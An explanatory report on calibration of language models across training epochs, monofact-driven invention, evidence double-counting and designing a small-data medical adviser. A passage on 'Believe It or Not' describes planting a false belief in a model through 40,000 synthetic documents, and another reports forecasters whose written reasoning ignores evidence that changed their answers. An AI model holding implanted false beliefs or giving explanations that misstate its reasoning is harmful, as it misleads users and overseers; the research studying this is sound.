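| 1 | 62% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

Stopping after four passes happens to give the true probability. Early stopping limits false certainty because each pass moves the model only part of the way toward it, but nothing in the single training example shows that four is the right number of passes.

When a model sees each training example only once, its training loss is a fair estimate of its held-out loss. Held-out loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so Aitchison argues that the training steps lead towards good calibration on average. This no longer holds in a second pass. Bayesian methods, which average predictions over many plausible parameter settings, have the same target as a single pass over fresh data. Aitchison therefore expects them to add little in single-pass pretraining but to remain useful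 when data repeat.

The argument assumes small learning rates and covers only the direction in which training moves the model's probabilities. A single pass may end long before those probabilities are right, so a model that starts out overconfident may still be overconfident afterwards.

Wu and colleagues, whose proofs about logistic regression with wrong labels came up earlier, also show that in their setting the mean squared gap between predicted and true probabilities is at most half the amount by which the loss exceeds its lowest possible value. If the loss is within 0.02 of that minimum, the typical gap is at most 10 percentage points. High accuracy doesn't limit this gap, because a model trained to the end may still choose the likelier answer in most cases while giving it far too high a probability. Developers who train past the lowest held-out loss because accuracy is still improving,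 as in reasoning fine-tuning, therefore need to check calibration separately.

### Two measures of calibration

Nobody knows the true probabilities behind real questions, so researchers compare a model's confidence with how often it is right. For the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort the answers into bins by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) · |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

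Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 51 are right, and 40 answers with 65% confidence, of which 26 are right. Accuracy is 85% in the first group and 65% in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6%.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the example it is 0.174. Lower is better for both measures, but they measure different things. A model that gave the same 100 answers, each with 77% confidence, would have an ECE of zero because 77 of the answers are right. Its Brier score would be slightly worse, at 0.177, because its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

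Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the number of bins and on how researchers measure a model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they usually take the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, they may average the token probabilities, or ask the question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer.

### Confidence during fine-tuning

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tracked accuracy and confidence while fine-tuning Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions. They trained it separately on equal numbers of questions it already answered reliably and questions it never got right. With the known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. By the end, average confidence was above 85% even in the model's wrong answers. With the unknown questions, accuracy and confidence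 rose together.

When training sets mixed known and unknown questions, calibration also worsened as the share of known questions grew. The researchers found this in four models and with both adapters and full fine-tuning. Training on unknown facts can damage what a model already knows, so the data that are better for calibration may be worse for recall. Removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on one test but worsened it on another, so filtering the training set isn't a dependable remedy.

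In Wang and colleagues' experiment, overconfidence came from continuing to train after there was nothing left to learn. Extra epochs also continue training past this point once a model has mastered its examples. But the researchers counted steps instead of epochs and had no equally long run on fresh questions, so they did not measure the effect of repetition itself.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, found that early checkpoints were better calibrated than late ones in both image classifiers and language models. As they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) more than doubled, from 2.8% to 6.3%, while its accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose more, from 95.3% to 96.7%, and its ECE rose less, from 2.4% to 3.1%.

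A later checkpoint can be better calibrated than an earlier one. Among the three checkpoints the researchers compared in detail from an image classifier's 200-epoch training run, ECE was highest at epoch 40 and lowest at epoch 60. The schedule also first cut the learning rate at epoch 60, to a fifth of its starting value, so the number of passes may not explain the minimum. In the language models, the well-calibrated reference checkpoints came after at most 15 fine-tuning steps, and for some datasets the best one was the pretrained model itself. At ordinary batch sizes, 15 steps are too few to finish one epoch, so some of the damage to calibration may come from fine-tuning itself, before any example repeats.

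### When calibration moves in both directions

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (April 2026) reports a much less regular pattern across 216 combinations of six models, three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics) and 12 ways of calculating confidence. Calibration was worse after fine-tuning in 112 combinations and better in 104, with 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements statistically significant. Calibration was worse at the last epoch than at the first in 110 combinations, but only two of these declines were significant. In runs of ten epochs, the calibration score could fall by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next.

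That score is the prediction-rejection ratio, which, unlike ECE, measures only how well a model's confidence ranks its answers by quality. It is calculated by discarding answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracking the average quality of those that remain. A ratio of 1 means that confidence ranks the answers as well as their true quality would, and 0 means that it does no better than random. If a model's average confidence rose from 70% to 95% but the order of its answers stayed the same, the ratio would not change, even if the model had become overconfident. The results are therefore compatible with the steady rise in ECE that the other two studies found.

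The even split between better and worse may also partly reflect how the researchers counted. Some of the 12 scores, such as entropy, go up when a model is *less* certain, and their changes are nearly equal and opposite to those for token probability. On question answering with the model BART, for example, the ratio rose by 0.63 for average token probability and fell by 0.64 for average token entropy. This suggests that the researchers did not reverse the sign of the uncertainty scores before comparing them, so some improvements appear as declines and some declines as improvements. For average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were in mathematics.

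The study's token-probability results support the idea that confidence can grow without better answers. From one epoch to the next, Llama 3.1 became more confident in 53% of its answers to the question-answering test, but only 8% of answers became both more confident and better. Confidence also tended to be slightly higher for questions that resembled the training data. By contrast, scores based on agreement between several sampled answers more often became too low. A developer who fine-tunes a model for longer therefore has to test the confidence score that users will see.

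### Using an early checkpoint as a reference

Xie and colleagues tried to combine the accuracy of a late checkpoint with the calibration of an early one. They saved an early copy of the model, then continued training with two extra penalties. One grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the early copy. The other compares the model's probability for each answer with how similar the question is to a typical question with that answer, as measured by the early copy's internal features. Kaplan and colleagues used a similar penalty to protect known facts.

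The choice of copy mattered. With Llama3-8B, ECE on three sets of science questions was:

| Training | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2% | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| Penalties based on a late copy | 9.7% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Penalties based on an early copy | 3.6% | 1.7% | 2.2% |

Accuracy with the early copy stayed within half a point of ordinary fine-tuning on all three sets. When the researchers trained on ARC-Easy and tested on everyday common-sense questions, the method cut ECE from 25.4% to 12.5%. That is still a large error, so a model whose confidence is reliable on familiar questions can still be poorly calibrated on other kinds.

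Wang and colleagues limited confidence only on examples the model had already mastered, identified by their low loss. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, the best version of their method cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 20.9% to 2.6% and raised accuracy from 73.6% to 77.4%. Temperature scaling, a common correction that rescales all of a finished model's scores by one constant, reduced ECE only to 18.9%.

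### Facts that appear only once

Good calibration can lead a model to invent facts when it writes freely instead of choosing among given answers. The computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that a calibrated model must invent facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of its training data made up of facts that appear only once, called *monofacts*.

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 documents, each giving one person's exact date of birth, and 2,000 of these facts appear only once, which makes the monofact rate 20%. Each of those 2,000 facts would have been new if its document had arrived last, so the chance that the next document contains a new fact is also about 20%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method from 1953. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it hasn't seen. But each person not in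 the training set has one true date of birth and tens of thousands of false ones, and the model can't tell from the data which is true. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, give the full bound:

invention rate ≥ M − C − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 · ln(6/δ)/n)

M is the monofact rate, C is the miscalibration, n is the number of training statements and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The constant m describes how far false statements outnumber true ones. The last two terms are corrections that approach zero when the dataset is large and false statements far outnumber true ones. In the example, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root alone is 5.4 percentage points, which lowers a perfectly calibrated model's guaranteed invention rate to about 14%.

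C measures miscalibration, but is calculated differently from expected calibration error (ECE). Statements to which the model gives similar probability are grouped together, and C is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probability the model gives each group and how often its statements occur in real documents. A model that only recited its training set would never invent anything, but its C would be at least about 20%, because it would give no probability to true facts it had not seen.

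Training on the same documents ten times does not lower the monofact rate in this formula, because each document still counts as one independent observation. Repetition can bring the invention rate below the minimum for a calibrated model only by making the model less calibrated.

The proof covers arbitrary facts, such as dates of birth, that cannot be inferred from a rule. It does not cover sums or comparisons of numbers, which a model can work out. It also assumes that every training statement is true, that each document contains one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt.

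### Repeating a few examples to reduce inventions

Miao and Kearns first tested the relationship on very simple models, which built statements about films by choosing each item (actor, co-star, title and so on) based on the one before. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of invented statements rose from almost zero to about half. The bound allows an invention rate this far below the monofact rate because miscalibration also rose.

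Adding an extra count for about 6% of the training statements halved the rate of inventions in some cases. Adding one for every statement changed nothing because the relative frequencies stayed the same, so repetition affects these simple models only when it is uneven.

Next, they fine-tuned four small language models on fictional biographies. For a T5-Small model whose training set had a monofact rate of 28%, they trained normally for two thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The model's inventions fell by about 40%, but its miscalibration rose. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but would have kept improving slowly without the extra repeats.

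The timing results are harder to explain:

| Models | Extra repeats at the start | Extra repeats at the end | Extra repeats at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (small and large) | Little change in inventions | Fewer inventions | Little change |
| GPT-2 (medium and large) | 8% to 10% fewer inventions | More inventions | Little change |

Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes a model very confident about the repeated facts, so it produces them more often and draws less often on facts it has barely learned. This fits the T5 results but doesn't explain why late repetition has the opposite effect in GPT-2. They suspect the difference in architecture is the cause. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots, so the 40% reduction may not carry over to them.

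A falling invention rate can also make a model look more useful than it is. If a model keeps repeating the same few biographies, it makes fewer false statements partly because it covers fewer people. Miao and Kearns warn that repeated facts may also appear in unrelated answers. They chose the repeated examples at random and expect repeating only monofacts to work better, but they did not test this.

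### Repeated training when most facts appear once

A model's statement that does not occur in its training data may be a new discovery rather than a false invention. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory by assuming that only some unseen statements are plausible. If half of the plausible ones are true, a model that draws on them would produce, on average, one discovery for every false invention.

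Their main test was in materials science. A model received a set of chemical elements, some required properties and a partial description of a crystal structure, and had to name the exact material. The training data came from the November 2024 version of a public database, and the test materials were added between then and September 2025. The researchers built training sets of equal size and varied the share of monofacts from 0% to 100%. Here, a monofact was the only training example for its combination of elements.

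After one epoch of training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b made more discoveries when its training data contained more monofacts (facts that appear only once). With 16 attempts at each material, its success rate rose from 21.3% with no monofacts to 27.8% with only monofacts. Its expected calibration error (ECE), calculated from how often the same answer recurred among the 16 attempts, stayed about level.

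They then trained the same model for three and five epochs in the final stage, on unchanged data. ECE now grew with the share of monofacts, while the success rate no longer did. Extra epochs helped when there were few monofacts, but a single epoch was best when there were many. This resembles the one-hot regression, in which overfitting did the most damage to facts with only one report. If several materials share the same elements, extra passes can reinforce what they have in common, but with a single example the model can't separate its peculiarities from the general pattern.

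The level ECE after one epoch also fits Aitchison's argument about fresh data. However, the experiment tests Kalai and Vempala's bound only indirectly, because the researchers measured ECE on answers to prompts, while the bound concerns the probability of unprompted statements. The researchers' own theory does not require discoveries to fall as calibration gets worse, since a larger calibration error lowers the guaranteed minimum but raises the possible maximum. They tried extra epochs on only one model and in only one of their two scientific fields.

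## Training an AI adviser on few cases

A hospital or law firm that wants to train its own AI adviser may have only a few hundred cases that experts have judged. Training on them for several epochs takes little compute, but a good benchmark score does not show that the resulting model is safe to consult. An adviser has to judge cases unlike those it trained on, state how uncertain its answers are, and indicate when the evidence is too weak to support one.

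Exam questions rarely test whether a model can detect that evidence is missing. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026) points out that medical exam questions, unlike real patients' accounts, contain everything needed for an answer. Small models also seldom decline to answer when they have the option. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B answered 69% of a set of medical questions correctly and abstained on 3%. On altered versions of the questions, its accuracy fell to 53%, but it still abstained on only 4%.

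### Repeated exposure and independent evidence

Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) adds that two different newspapers relying on one wire report would be slightly better evidence than two copies of the same newspaper, but weaker evidence than two separate reports.

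Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for this. If k reports have normally distributed errors of equal size, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, together they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reports. Ten articles that repeat the result of one medical trial have a ρ of 1 and are worth one report. Ten studies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they used the same patient register, are worth 1.8. The count also depends on the claim. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) notes that two articles can share a measurement for one claim and carry independent evidence for another.

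Ordinary training applies no such discount, and models come to prefer claims that recur in their data. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining four Qwen models on statements about well-known facts, some of them plausible but false. When a tenth of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. This rose to 27% to 33% when half were false, and to above 55% when at least nine tenths were. The share of unclear answers stayed about the same, so the models mostly switched answers without becoming less sure. More false statements also meant fewer true ones, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of repeating the false claim.

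A model can also learn a false claim from many documents derived from one source. For *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues described a world in which a false claim was true, then had a language model turn the description into 40,000 varied documents. After training on these and an equal amount of web text, Llama 3.3 70B used the claim in related tasks. It usually maintained the claim even when told it had just been trained on something false. The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic science.

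Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested copies more directly. They first put false news reports about invented people in the prompt and asked models whether the claims were true:

| Model | Accepted after one report | After three identical copies from different outlets | After three copies labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
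| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the label. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase from one report to three could have been due to chance. Gemini followed the label, but then also rejected true claims about invented people, so it seems to have treated the label as a general warning.

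Metales and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model on a stream of claims. It learned 86% of the false claims about invented people when it trained on every copy, and 83% when it trained only on the first report of each claim. The software replayed claims during training, so the model saw even a single report several times. For a model trained this way, removing duplicates does little good once a false claim is in the training set. Removing them helped more at an earlier stage, when a second model decided which claims to train on. Showing that model one report from each group of copies cut the false claims it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points.

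Telling a model to count each source once is a riskier remedy. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and compared the models' answers with the exact probability. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate when the reports from each source were identical. But it made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate when the reports' errors were independent, because both models followed it and so ignored useful evidence.

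### Forecasters trained on a few thousand questions

Forecasting is a good test of advice under uncertainty because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model for one epoch on 2,113 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model made eight attempts at each question, searching for information published before a cutoff date and then giving a probability. The reward was one minus the Brier score. On 265 later questions, the model's expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share it answered rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

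The forecasts were still not very informative. Their Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 but worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. The market's own prices scored 0.189. Training had made the model's confidence more realistic, but the model still had little ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate calibrator with 1 billion parameters, trained while the forecaster was left unchanged. The calibrator takes a question and another model's forecast, and produces a range of plausible probabilities. The middle of the range becomes the new forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is. Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator for 15 epochs on 7,824 questions, chose the best versions by their Brier score on 1,917 later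 questions, and tested those versions on 1,614 even later ones.

For forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4, the calibrator cut ECE from 0.104 to 0.027 and the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. Platt scaling, a correction with only two constants, did almost as well, at 0.034 and 0.129. The difference was larger on questions from another platform, Kalshi. There, Platt scaling, which had been fitted to a different kind of question, raised the ECE of Qwen3-32B from 0.097 to 0.148, while the calibrator lowered it to 0.059.

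One epoch worked well for a model learning from its own attempts, and fifteen worked well for a small calibrator trained at a very low learning rate. Other projects may need a different number.

A forecaster's explanation also doesn't reliably show which evidence led to its answer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, removed influential articles from a forecaster's prompt. In 23% of the cases where the removal mattered most, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not. Experts who review an adviser therefore need to test how its answers respond to evidence, as well as read its reasons.

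### Advisers in law and medicine

Shin (2026) built XLaw-JP-27B, a legal adviser, by fine-tuning a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters on 241 examples for two epochs. He had the model answer past questions from the Japanese bar exam, kept 150 answers that matched the official key, and added 91 contract reviews. Fine-tuning raised the model's average exam score by 3 to 8 points out of 175. Searching a legal database for relevant statutes and cases had already added 17 to 25 points. With both, and a majority vote over four answers, the adviser passed the multiple-choice section of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams, none of which Shin had used for training.

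The adviser had serious weaknesses that the totals don't show. It earned 87% of the points in civil law but only 49% in constitutional law, no better than before fine-tuning. On patent questions it scored 12 out of 40, where guessing would give about 8. Even when given the right article of the Civil Code, it misjudged about one statement in five.

More training data did not solve this. When Shin used 15,000 machine-written examples with short answers, the model learned to stop reasoning. The 150 long answers worked better, probably because the model had written them itself and they kept its usual way of working through a question.

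*BACTA-GPT* (2025), which helps to design clinical trials, used even less data. Its developers wrote 32 example designs by hand and added reworded copies. Three epochs worked best. They had first tried putting examples in the prompt, but the results were inconsistent.

Training on expert writing can teach a model to sound like an expert while making it less faithful to the facts of the case. In all nine comparisons in *Actionable Feedback* (2026), fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less well supported by the patient's record. Clinicians may draw on information that isn't in the record, and a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a fine-tuned model cited a nonexistent subsection to support a wrong answer. This lowers an accuracy score no more than any other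 wrong answer, but a lawyer might rely on the citation.

Training on patient records also creates a privacy risk. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) followed models through up to ten epochs of training on clinical cases. Fine-tuning improved their diagnoses, but memorisation could increase from the early epochs, so a short run may not protect patients' details.

### A design for 400 cases

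Suppose a hospital has 400 past cases in which specialists judged whether a patient should change treatment. It could use the oldest 260 to train the adviser and choose the settings, the next 40 to recalibrate it, and the newest 100 for a final test. Some of the steps have better support than others:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Keep cases that share a patient or source together | Inference from the effect of leaked test questions |
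| Test on newer cases | Common practice, but its benefit here is inference |
| Try several epoch counts | Direct evidence that the best count varies |
| Choose by Brier score as well as accuracy | Direct evidence from forecasting; inference for expert advice |
| Compare with cases in the prompt | Direct evidence, with mixed results |
| Recalibrate on untouched cases | Direct evidence, but from much larger sets |
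| Test with key facts missing | Used in clinical evaluation; inference for this adviser |

Several specialists should label each case separately with a probability, because their disagreement is useful information and because training does not reliably filter out a mistake that one expert makes consistently. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The largest of his main models assigned the right answer 59% of the probability when the errors were random, but 49% when the errors followed a consistent false rule.

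The hospital should link cases that concern the same patient or come from the same published report, and never split a linked group between training and testing. Linking cases by patient or trial number is safer than linking them by similar wording. The text-matching software that Metales and colleagues tested found 92% of lightly edited news reports, but none of 200 that a language model had reworded. If the hospital divides cases by date and a linked group falls on both sides of the cutoff, it can drop the group's older cases from training. *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) uses 1,895 older cases for training and 207 from 2025 for testing, so that the models cannot have seen the test cases in pretraining.

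**Epochs.** The hospital can divide the 260 cases into five parts and try 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs. For each count, it trains five models, each on four parts, and tests each model on the part left out. This gives a held-out prediction for all 260 cases instead of only 52. Two learning rates and three random seeds bring the total to 150 runs, but even the longest run processes only about 3,300 examples. Using several seeds matters because Shin's scores for the same system varied by 10 to 16 points from seed to seed. At each epoch count, the hospital should also check whether the model reproduces patients' details.

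**Brier score.** Suppose that after 4 epochs the adviser is right in 80% of cases and always 80% confident, while after 16 epochs it is right in 82% and always 97% confident. The longer run is more accurate, but its Brier score is worse (0.170 against 0.160). Recalibration could reverse this, because the second adviser would score 0.148 if it stated 82% every time. The hospital should therefore compare the scores before and after a trial recalibration on held-out predictions. If the difference is small, the shorter run is safer, because it needs less correction and has had less time to memorise records.

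The main alternative to training the model on the 260 cases is to put the most similar ones in the prompt, with the specialists' judgements, each time it answers. Published results favour different methods for different tasks. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* reports that the best score for finding symptoms in health records was 0.74 with examples in the prompt and 0.86 with fine-tuning. But retrieval helped Shin's legal adviser more than fine-tuning did.

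Examples may also teach form better than judgement. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), among the answers that experts commented on, adding examples to the prompt cut the share criticised for format from 28% to 6%. The share criticised for applying the law poorly to the facts fell only from 36% to 31%.

Similar cases can also help measure confidence. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) bases confidence on how often physicians agreed about comparable patients, and sends the least certain cases for review. In a simulation, bringing remaining errors down to 5% took 28% fewer reviews with this method than with the model's stated confidence.

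Forty cases are enough to estimate one or two constants for recalibrating the model, but a more flexible correction would probably fit noise. Dai and colleagues had 1,917 questions for this step. The hospital should fit the correction after choosing the model and before looking at the final test.

**Missing evidence.** For the final test, the hospital can make a second version of each case with a decisive finding removed. A good adviser should become less confident or ask for the finding. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) scores clinical models on abstention and on recognising missing evidence, separately from diagnostic accuracy. The training set should also include cases that the specialists could not decide, though too many could teach the adviser to withhold answers it could have given.

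### What 100 test cases can show

If the adviser is right in 80 of the 100 test cases, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. Its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error would take 400 test cases, which is the hospital's whole collection.

Linked cases make the result even less certain. If the 100 cases come from 50 patients with two cases each, and errors on the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the test gives about as much information as 67 independent cases, and the standard error rises to 4.9 points. Sarfati and colleagues allow for a similar problem by resampling whole questions instead of individual answers when they calculate uncertainty. The hospital could likewise resample patients instead of individual cases.

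A small test is also unreliable for telling which of two advisers is better. Suppose the trained adviser is right in 12 cases that the untrained one gets wrong, and the untrained one is right in 6 that the trained one gets wrong. The trained adviser leads by 6 cases, but two equally good advisers would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

Measuring calibration takes even more data. If a perfectly calibrated adviser gives 100 answers, all with about 80% confidence, and the hospital sorts them into ten bins of ten, chance alone will produce an ECE of around 0.10. On the 265-question test by Afifi and colleagues, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would probably have an ECE of 0.05 to 0.08. The improvement they report is more believable because calibration also improved in two other versions of the experiment.

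Real evaluations can be much smaller. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* compared two models with a hospital's cancer specialists on 17 patients. In 16 cases, or 94%, one model agreed with the specialists on whether to aim for a cure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 100%. That model named the same first treatment as the specialists in only six cases.

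Rare but dangerous mistakes are the hardest to rule out. If the adviser makes no dangerous recommendations in 100 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, so the hospital would have to keep reviewing its recommendations after putting it into use.
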